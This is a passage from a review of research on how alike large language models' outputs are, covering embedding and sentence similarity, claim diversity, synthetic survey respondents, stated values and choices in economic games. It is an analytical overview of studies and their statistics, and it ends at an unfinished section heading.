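In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding similarity matches the similarity readers perceive. They took 90 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat prompts and edited some to change the form but not the content. Three people rated the overall similarity of each pair, and in a second round three people rated similarity in meaning and in form separately. Meaning and form both mattered to the overall rating, but meaning mattered more.

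Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.140, too low to distinguish from zero. The raters gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 a score of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

A measure that matches sentences between two answers did better, with a correlation of 0.606 with meaning, although it used the same embedding model. A single vector for a whole answer mostly captures its general subject, while sentence matching can detect when two answers on the same subject make different points. With only 90 pairs, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

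Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts with 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they calculated the average distance D between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random pairs drawn across all prompts and models. They combined the three in one score:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

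A score of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
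| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.51 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of closing remark | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models give similar answers in different words. The answers are close in general content, grammar and emotional tone. They differ more in vocabulary, and most of all in how they open and close.

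The score for embeddings is high largely because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts and so resemble the null comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. The distances themselves are less extreme, with two models' answers 74% further apart than two answers from one model. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures, not as an absolute level of agreement. People in their study rated answers but didn't write any, so the scores can't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's would be.

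Differences in style can make a group of models look more varied than its decisions are. Two models that recommend the same plan have made the same choice, even if one writes a list with headers and the other writes a friendly paragraph.

### Embedding distance across releases

Patel and colleagues sorted 68 models from twelve companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026, into nine periods. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance between models from different companies. This distance fell by roughly a fifth on the Alternative Uses Task and by a small amount on 100 Infinity-Chat prompts, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

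To keep companies with many models from dominating the results, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period. The trend was downward every time on both sets of prompts. However, they used a single small embedding model and did not control for answer length. The larger decline is also based on only ten everyday objects.

Qiu and colleagues compared one release each from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five open-weight model families. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues' findings. But the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, and the models shared slightly fewer word sequences. By these measures, newer models are more alike in their general subject matter but differ more in the particular points they make.

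Part of the rise in sentence-level distance may come from differences in length. The average difference in length between two models' answers grew by 31.5%, and a long answer has more sentences with no counterpart in a short one. Embedding distance depends little on length, so it could fall while sentence-level distance rose.

Qiu and colleagues also found that each model had become more repetitive. Of the 22 measures on which the spread within a model changed significantly, 17 showed a decrease. This matters for the distance between models too, because a random answer from one model differs from a random answer from another partly by chance. If the vectors have length one, the expected cosine distance between answers from models A and B is

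½ (V_A + V_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²)

where V_A and V_B are the variances within each model, and μ_A and μ_B are the mean vectors of their answers. Suppose that both variances and the squared distance between the means are 0.20. The expected distance is then 0.30. If both variances fall to 0.15 while the distance between the means stays the same, it drops to 0.25. The models now look more alike, although their average answers are no closer together.

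Some of the decline that Patel and colleagues found may have arisen this way. They collected one answer per model for each prompt, so they could not separate the two causes. In either case, someone who asks several models once each gets less varied answers. But this explanation would mean that each company's models are becoming more predictable, rather than adopting other models' answers.

Newer models are about as repetitive as older ones on the original measure. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across 15 mostly recent models, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models.

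### One-word answers across releases

The One-Word Census avoids embeddings but gives no simple trend either. Parikh compared 58 models from six companies by answer-choice surprisal, which is lower when other models often give the same answer. Scores fell across releases in four of the six lineages:

| Lineage | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 bits (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 bits (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
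| Gemini | 2.11 bits (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 bits (3.6 Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 bits (4.20) | 1.17 bits (4.5) |
| Qwen | 1.98 bits (2.5 72B) | 1.20 to 1.57 bits (Qwen 3 releases) |

Claude models followed the same path at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the panel. Some later releases then moved away from the common answers, including Opus 5 at 1.67 bits and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, while others stayed close to them, including Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35. Fable 5 also moved away, but in its case at least, the change reflects fixed habits, such as always naming gouda. These habits make it differ more from other models without making its own answers less predictable.

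Scores for DeepSeek's models show no steady trend. They rose from 1.61 bits for one version of V3 to 3.23 for V3.2, then fell to between 1.8 and 1.9 for the two V4 models. Both V3 versions descend from the same base model, so the rise between them came from later training.

Across the six lineages, later models gave more conventional answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent trend comes from comparing models of different sizes.

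Many of the models in the panel are recent, so older models could look unusual just because they are old. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed. As with embedding distance, a fall in surprisal can still come partly from less random variation within each model, since the scores correlated strongly with within-model spread across the panel (0.85).

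### The range of factual claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by measuring the diversity of claims in models' answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop. They used another model to split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program to group claims with the same meaning. For each model and topic, they calculated the effective number of claims with the same entropy formula that gives the effective number of answers.

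Wright and colleagues also adjusted for uneven sampling. A model with many rare claims needs a larger sample before most of them appear, so comparing samples of equal size would understate its range. They estimated how much of each model's full range its sample had captured, then reduced the samples until that share was equal across models.

Between late 2022 and 2025, the range of claims widened in the Llama, Gemma and GPT families but not in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains over their predecessors. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, and models that could draw on web pages made a wider range. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, which can go into more detail, because the adjustment for sampling doesn't remove the effect of length.

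Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the web pages averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's figure is about 16% lower. The true gap is probably larger, because the 40 pages captured a smaller share of the web's range than the samples did of the models' range.

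The web pages are a rough human baseline, since many different people wrote them. But those people were not answering the 200 prompts, and some may have used a chatbot by the time of the search in January 2026.

### Why the trends disagree

| Study | What changed across releases | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Embedding distance between companies' models | Smaller |
| Qiu and colleagues | Embedding distance between models | Smaller |
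| Qiu and colleagues | Sentence-level distance between models | Larger |
| Parikh | Conformity of one-word answers | Higher in four lineages, partly reversed in Claude, unsteady in DeepSeek |
| Wright and colleagues | Range of claims within each model | Wider, except in Qwen |

The two findings that contrast most sharply, the wider range of claims and the falling embedding distances, can both be true because Wright and colleagues measured each model separately. If two models both double the number of claims they make about the Berlin Wall, but make exactly the same claims, each has a wider range and the two agree completely. A wider range of claims within each model therefore doesn't show whether models are growing more alike.

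Wright and colleagues' finding also seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models have become more repetitive, but Qiu and colleagues asked exactly the same question at least 30 times, whereas Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 ways. A newer model can respond more predictably to any one wording and still bring up different facts when a user asks for an essay instead of a summary. The variety of its answers then depends more on what users ask and less on chance.

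The studies also cover different models. Qiu and colleagues followed only open-weight families over time, and Wright and colleagues used a mostly open-weight panel. Neither trend includes Claude, Gemini or Grok, three of the lineages in which Parikh found the clearest movement. The sentence-level divergence may not hold for the largest commercial models, which Qiu and colleagues left out because collecting dozens of answers per prompt would have cost too much.

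## Survey answers and stated values

Survey answers are easier to compare than long texts because every respondent chooses from the same fixed options. Studies differ in what they count as a respondent. In some, one model plays hundreds of people, and researchers check whether its answers vary as much as real people's do. In others, models from several companies each answer without an assigned persona.

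Only comparisons between different companies' models directly test whether a population of models has less varied opinions than people. One company's model might give every Catholic it imitates the same view of abortion, while another company's model gives them all the opposite view.

### How one model plays many people

A synthetic respondent is a model told to answer a survey as a person with a given profile. A researcher writes a short description of the person, adds a survey question and records which option the model picks. One profile in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) describes a US voter in 2020 who is a Hispanic, Roman Catholic man with a graduate degree. Market researchers use synthetic respondents to test products and messages because they cost much less than interviews.

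A faithful imitation of a population would reproduce both its average answer and its disagreement. If 80% of the real people with a given profile hold a belief, about 80% of the synthetic people with that profile should hold it too.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) recounts that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, an early model, several nuanced social-science questions and found zero or near-zero variation in its answers. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded as if a matter of opinion had one right answer.

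Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer survey questions as people with various social and political profiles. On average, its answers resembled those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, but they varied less. The links between people's characteristics and their opinions also often differed from those in the survey, and some reversed direction.

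### Unanimous subgroups

Li and colleagues used the 2020 edition of the same survey. They sorted 6,475 respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and wrote one profile for each subgroup. GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 then answered one question about abortion law and one about unauthorized immigrants. Li and colleagues calculated the probability that each model gave to each option, rather than sampling answers.

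They measured disagreement with the variation ratio, which is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. If 97 of 100 answers are the same, the variation ratio is 0.03. The table shows how many subgroups were almost unanimous, with a variation ratio below 0.05.

| Respondents | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% of subgroups | 30% of subgroups |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
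| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | not given |

The human figures are probably too high, because the subgroups average only 16 people and some are much smaller. A subgroup with one member is unanimous by definition. The chance that two answers about abortion match is 0.70 when every subgroup counts equally, but 0.44 when larger subgroups count for more. The true gap between people and the two largest models is therefore likely wider than the table shows.

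The level of detail in the profiles also changed the models' majority opinion. When the profiles included all four characteristics, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. When the profiles included fewer characteristics or none, the models mostly chose to always allow it, as half of the real respondents did. In a real survey, the majority opinion can't change with the number of characteristics used to group respondents, because the subgroups add up to the whole sample.

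Li and colleagues suggest that models give the majority answer because training rewards correct predictions. Suppose 60% of a group believe one thing and 40% another. A model that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen member's answer 60% of the time. If it gave the two answers in those proportions instead, it would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

The argument does not fit the first stage of training well. A base model predicts text best when it gives each continuation its true probability, so it should learn the 60:40 split. The argument is more plausible for later stages, which reward whole answers.

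### Profiles that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès created a synthetic respondent for each of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each participant to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and both models answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered.

People with similar profiles often disagree, so the profile explained 19% of the variance in the human answers, compared with 69.5% for Gemini and 73.1% for GPT-5-mini. The table scales the variance so that the total for people is 1. The models' totals and remainders are approximate because they are calculated from these percentages.

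| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Gemini's answers vary almost as much as people's overall, but its answers for people with the same profile vary only about a third as much as those people's real answers. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about a fifth. Measuring only the total variation would reveal little of this gap. Asking the model again does not make up the difference, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the profile left unexplained in people.

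The synthetic answers to the 15 questions also vary along fewer independent dimensions than people's answers do, about five compared with almost ten, as measured by the participation ratio. So if one knows a few of a respondent's answers, the rest are easier to guess for a synthetic respondent than for a person.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the same exaggeration in two Claude and two Llama models. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. A synthetic population can therefore have too little variation within groups even when it exaggerates the differences between them.

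In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) compared six models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They gave the models profiles that specified an age, sex, social class, education and country. The models' average answers differed significantly from people's in 94.4% of the 90 combinations of model and question. In 60.8% of cases, the average answer of two real people was closer to the population average than the synthetic average was. These figures measure accuracy, and the paper did not report how far the six models agreed with one another.

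### Models answering as themselves

The most direct comparison with people comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). In its questionnaire, ten models (five from American companies and five from Chinese ones) and 47 people in the United States rated how much each of 40 short descriptions of a person's priorities resembled them. The ratings yield scores on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, benevolence, power and self-direction.

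Huang and colleagues then correlated each respondent's ten scores with those of every other respondent. A correlation of 1 means two respondents' scores rise and fall together across the ten values, and a negative correlation means they tend to have opposite priorities. The correlation was above 0.85 for every pair of models that did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.70 with the others. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

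The difference is large, but the comparison is biased toward agreement between the models in two ways. There are 1,081 pairs of people and only 45 pairs of models, and a larger set of pairs will usually contain more extreme values. Each model's scores are also averaged over 50 runs, with five wordings and random item order, whereas each person answered once.

Averaging removes random variation, which raises correlations. If two respondents had identical priorities but half the variance in their scores on any one occasion was noise, their scores would correlate at 0.5 if each answered once and at 0.98 if each averaged 50 answers. Models run at a temperature of zero are much less noisy than this, so averaging is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

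Each model's scores on the Chinese questionnaire correlated with its English scores at 0.954 or higher, so the questionnaire's language doesn't explain the agreement.

The models' average scores also correlated with the people's average at 0.91. Value Compass, a project that evaluates models' values, reports that most models rank the Schwartz values in the order found across cultures, with small differences such as DeepSeek-V3's distinctive preference for conformity. The models seem to share the priorities of an average person, from which individual people depart in many directions.

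### The same values at different distances

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants on the same ten values and got a more complicated result. Each model answered 150,000 queries. Some prompts described a situation, such as economic pressure, so not every answer reflects a model's default behavior.

Of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues present in detail, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of any single country. This again measures how much each model's own answers vary. Answers also became more concentrated over successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families.

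Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values. Nine of the 12 leading closed models came closest to the rarest of five human types, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up 10.5% of the survey's participants. Six of those nine models came from OpenAI. The other three of the 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to another type, whose members put more weight on authority. The convergence therefore looks weaker when one counts companies instead of models.

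Some models are further apart than people typically are. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 units from the average person and Doubao 0.536, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance between people of 0.527.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the high correlations that Huang and colleagues found, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level or range of the scores, while distance does. If one respondent's scores are always twice as far from the average as another's, in the same direction, the correlation is 1 but the distance may be large. Two models can rank the values in the same order but differ greatly in how strongly they endorse them. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an outlier in both studies, so its ranking also differs.

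### Preferences between tasks, people and countries

Stated values only weakly predict what models or people choose. Huang and colleagues gave both groups a values questionnaire and had them pick actions in everyday dilemmas. The values behind their choices correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Some researchers therefore study choices between concrete options.

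In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the tasks were questions of ten types. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and product recommendations, and they generally favored explaining concepts. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the ten types was 0.79.

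One type of question probably raises this measure of agreement between models. Wang and colleagues let models write freely, then wrote questions to elicit similar texts. Nearly every model ranked these questions first. Models may agree less about the questions people actually ask.

In another experiment, the tasks came from nine sectors of the economy, and the correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. Professional and technical work ranked high and real estate low, but some pairs of models showed no agreement or slightly opposite preferences.

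Results were also mixed when the models chose what to do. When they could write about anything, another model labeled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. When they had web access and could run programs, their activities differed. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical images, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Wang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows whether 0.79 is high. Many people might also prefer explaining a concept to judging a stranger's conduct.

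The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks well-known people, companies and countries by how much models favor them. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built it, asked six models questions such as which of two countries they trust more to be a force for good. The models were told only to be a helpful assistant and had no profile to imitate. Readers can compare models from different companies, but the dashboard gives no overall figure for their agreement and includes no human answers.

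| Items | Agreement between models | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Values questionnaire (Huang and colleagues) | Correlation above 0.85 without Gemini, which averages 0.70 | Correlation from −0.79 to 0.98 |
| World Values Survey items (Zhang and colleagues) | At least 0.969 apart for one pair | 0.527 apart on average |
| Types of question (Wang and colleagues) | Median rank correlation 0.79 | Not measured |
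| Sectors of work (Wang and colleagues) | Rank correlation mostly 0.5 to 0.6 | Not measured |
| People, companies and countries (Phan and colleagues) | No overall figure | Not measured |

### Whether preferences converge as models grow

Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models have more coherent preferences and that these preferences converge across model families. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome. They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life.

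The experiments by Wang and colleagues support the claim about coherence. More capable models were less likely to have contradictory preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The evidence for convergence is weaker. Strong models tended to agree more with other strong models, but weak models also agreed more with other weak ones. This looks like two groups with different preferences rather than a steady increase in agreement.

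A model's preferences may also depend on its deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that this context changed how models ranked countries. If so, two models that agree when tested without a deployment context may disagree when used in different products, and a shared context might make other models' answers more similar.

Anthropic also found that individual models vary significantly in how they prioritize values such as business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity, with no clear pattern by company. Its researchers suggest that more specific guidance could help models with these values.

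### How the form of a question changes the result

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, as reported in *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026). The models' answers had systematically higher entropy than those of real respondents, meaning they were more evenly spread across the options. This is strong evidence that models do not always concentrate on one option.

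However, the models' answers also depended on the order of the options. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that correcting for the order and labels of the options brings models' survey answers closer to an even split. The American Community Survey mostly asks about topics like housing and work, on which a model has no answer of its own.

A model's preference for a position in the list of options can look like diversity. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options, and a researcher shuffles the options each time. Every option then gets a quarter of the answers, so the effective number of answers is 4. If people split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, their effective number is only about 3. The model looks more diverse than the people, although its choice doesn't depend on what the options say.

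Suppose that models from ten companies share this habit. They all give the same answer if they get the options in the same order, but their answers look unrelated if each gets a different random order. A survey that shuffles the options can therefore show high entropy even if the models would agree completely when given the same text.

Such habits are common in forced choices, which make the model pick one of two options. In the question experiment by Wang and colleagues, six of the 20 models favored one position so strongly that it would win at least 76% of choices between equally attractive questions. Their statistical model separates the two influences. The probability of choosing option i over option j is

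P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j + α)))

where β_i and β_j measure how attractive the options are, and α is the advantage that option i gets from its position. The Center for AI Safety instead asks about each pair in both orders and records a tie if the answer changes with the order.

Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement. If ten models each give the same option a probability of 52% and always report the more likely option, all ten answers match. If the answers were sampled according to those probabilities instead, they would look almost evenly divided. A ranking based on many such choices shows which options the models favor, but may hide how slight the preference is.

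Rating scales create a similar problem. Suppose that models from several companies all give the five points of a scale the probabilities 30%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 40%. A researcher can turn these into a single answer in three ways:

| Method | Answer | Apparent diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Round the average score of 3.2 | 3 from every model | None |
| Take the most probable point | 5 from every model | None |
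| Draw one point at random | Usually 1 or 5 | Two models differ 72% of the time |

The models are identical in all three cases. Sampling makes them look diverse because each model spreads probability over several answers. Rounding gives them all the same answer, even though each model assigns it a low probability.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 models that return probabilities instead of text. The models played 100 real Lithuanian employees and answered 68 questions about work. Averaged over respondents, the models' probabilities were much closer to the real distribution of answers than their rounded answers were. Some of the variation that seems to be missing from a synthetic survey may have disappeared when the researcher reduced each set of probabilities to one number.

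That can't explain the result of Li and colleagues, who used the probabilities themselves. But probabilities are also an imperfect measure, because models trained as assistants often choose a different option in their text from the one with the highest probability at the start of the reply, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note in their review of earlier work.

How much a model's answers vary also depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 which emoji fits a tweet, five times per tweet. Even at a low temperature of 0.2, more than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers, whereas both models answered mathematics questions consistently. The near-zero variation that Park and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 therefore does not hold for all models and subjective questions.

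Asking models for free text instead of numerical ratings can restore some of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès report that Maier and colleagues (2025) asked synthetic consumers to react to products in their own words, then converted each reaction to a rating by comparing its embedding with those of reference statements. Across 57 product surveys, the ratings had a realistic spread, and the products' ranking matched the human one about 90% as well as a repeat of the human survey would. Asking directly for a number tends to produce unrealistic distributions, so surveys that do this may understate the variety in a model's answers.

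## Choices in economic games

In economic games, players make decisions about money or points instead of giving opinions. Most of their answers are single numbers, and economists have decades of records of how people play the same games. Most comparisons between models and people use five games.

In the dictator game, one player splits a sum with a second player, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average, whereas a purely selfish player would keep everything. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. People offer about 40% on average and often reject offers below roughly 30%.

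In the trust game, a sender passes some money to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. People typically send half, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. In the public goods game, each member of a group can put tokens into a shared pool. In a common four-player version, each token in the pool pays every member 0.4 tokens, so the group gains but the contributor loses. People contribute about half of their tokens at first and fewer in later rounds.

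In the guessing game, or beauty contest, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses average about 37.

Individuals differ widely around these averages. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) used data from an earlier experiment with 82 women. In that experiment's dictator game, about 30% of the women gave away less than a tenth of their money, and about 30% gave away at least three-tenths.

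### How much one model's choices vary

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models make five decisions 100 times each. The models chose how much to give in a dictator game, how much to offer in an ultimatum game, the lowest ultimatum offer they would accept, how much to contribute in a public goods game, and how many boxes to open in a gamble where one of 100 boxes hides a bomb. For each decision, they divided the standard deviation of the choices by the width of the permitted range, then averaged the five results.

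| Respondents | Average spread |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 |
| People | 0.231 |

GPT-4o gave away exactly half in all 100 dictator games and was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. DeepSeek always contributed half of its tokens and opened 50 boxes. Llama, a much smaller model, varied almost as much as people. Each model ran at its default temperature, which was 0.3 for DeepSeek and 1 for GPT-4o, so DeepSeek's very low variation may partly reflect its lower temperature.

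The four models also differed from one another. GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen accepted lower offers than people did, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek contributed more than people to the common pool, and Qwen contributed less. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models varied considerably from one another, even though two of the four made nearly the same choices each time they repeated a game.

The human data came from Mei and colleagues, whose 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people shaped much of the early discussion. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of 15 such comparisons, quotes their finding that model behavior was on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". That finding concerns old models, and the kind of test used does not measure variety. It draws one choice by a model and one by a person, then compares how common each choice is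 among people. A model that always makes the same popular choice therefore passes easily. GPT-4o passed this kind of test in every game that Wang and colleagues tried.

Language models do worse when their whole distribution of choices is compared with people's. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) covers seven of the games that Mei and colleagues used. In 39 of its 40 comparisons with language models, models built to reproduce human decisions came closer to people's distribution of choices, and the other showed no significant difference.

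### Guessing games and depth of reasoning

Economists often explain the spread of people's guesses with level-k reasoning, which assumes that players think a different number of steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses at random, or 50 on average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. In general, a level-k player guesses

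50 × (2/3)^k

which approaches zero as k grows. Zero is the game's equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing their guess alone. People's guesses spread over several of these levels, with many between 22 and 33 and a smaller group near 50 or above. The average of about 37 falls between the two groups.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in this game. Each size concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers. The largest guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is the result of multiplying 100, instead of 50, by two-thirds twice.

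Raising the temperature widened the peak around a model's usual guess but did not produce several peaks like those in the human data. Human choices vary because people reason to different depths, whereas temperature only adds noise to one depth. When Teo pooled models of different sizes and settings, all from one model family, the relative dispersion of their choices rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

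Teo describes these models as static players because they did not adjust their play over a repeated game as people do. In a ten-round public goods game with 20 tokens per round, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. But when the prompt stated the other players' average contribution, the largest model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, about as much as cooperative people do. Among people, such responses produce a gradual decline in contributions, which the model did not reproduce.

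Models from different companies have sometimes made the same guess. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in a three-player version of the guessing game. Later models reason further. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed around 18 on average. However, an average doesn't show whether the models agreed, and two models choosing 50 are too few to establish a pattern.

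### When fixed choices make a group narrow

As the oak and maple example showed, choices can vary across a group of models even if each model always makes the same choice. Suppose ten people each receive $100 in a dictator game and give away $0, $0, $0, $20, $30, $40, $40, $50, $50 and $50. Their average gift is $28, as in real experiments, and the variance is 416.

Now suppose that five companies' models play the same game many times, and that each model's gifts vary around its average with a standard deviation of $2. The variance within each model is then 4, and the total variance is 4 plus the variance of the models' average gifts.

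| Group | Usual gifts | Variance within models | Variance between models | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | $45, $50, $50, $50, $55 | 4 | 10 | 14 | $3.70 |
| Different models | $5, $10, $30, $50, $60 | 4 | 464 | 468 | $21.60 |
| People | $0 to $50 | – | – | 416 | $20.40 |

Gifts from the similar models vary far less than the people's gifts, while gifts from the different models vary slightly more. Repeating the game with a single model would not reveal this difference, because every model in both groups has a standard deviation of $2. Since each model varies so little, a group's gifts vary less than these people's only if the standard deviation of the models' average gifts is below about $20.

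Variance can also overstate diversity when choices are extreme. If half of the models always gave nothing and the other half always gave $50, the variance would be 625, well above the human figure. But the models would make only two different gifts, while the effective number for the ten people is about 4.5.

### Choices by models from different companies

The dictator game provides the best evidence that models from different companies make similar choices. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight companies with ten wordings of the instructions, each repeated ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). In all these conditions, most models' offers centered on an even split, far above the human average of 28%.

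Models do not completely agree on how much to give away. Those from Anthropic and DeepSeek rarely chose anything but an even split, while those from Google, xAI and Meta often gave away more than half. Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did. In Einwiller and colleagues' study, each model converted its own written answers into numbers, so some differences could come from that step.

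Between November 2023 and January 2024, Ou and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard with people in the trust game. In a single-round game, all three models sent about half their money on average, as people did, but the standard deviation of people's transfers was twice that of any one model's. Claude sent slightly more than the other two models.

The three models differed more in how much they returned. In the first round of a six-round game with the same partner, ChatGPT-4 returned 51% of what it could, while Claude and Bard returned between 17% and 21%. The human average was 34%. Ou and colleagues asked each model to play many games against itself within one request, so the choices may not be independent. This makes the spread within each model less reliable than the large difference between the models' averages.

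*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models. In the ultimatum game, the average offer was between 47% and 51% for seven models, 40% for one, 60% for another, and between 20% and 22% for the remaining three. Each model's average hardly changed between runs of 50 games, but the standard deviation across the twelve averages was about 13 percentage points. The overall average of 42.5% was close to the human figure of 40%, although only one model matched that figure individually.

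Much of the variety among the twelve models comes from the seven in Alibaba's Qwen family. Their average offers ranged from 22% to 60%. In the first round of the public goods game, their contributions ranged from 15% to 100%, a wider spread than among the models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta, which all contributed between 50% and 55% on average. All four then raised their contributions over ten rounds, while people usually lower theirs.

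Models can respond very differently to offers in the ultimatum game. When Bin Tareaf presented the same offers to every model, Google's Gemma 2 rejected nearly all of them, even though rejecting an offer meant getting nothing, while Qwen3 8B accepted every offer. If a mixed group of these models played the game, the outcome would depend heavily on which model received the offer.

### Cooperation across companies

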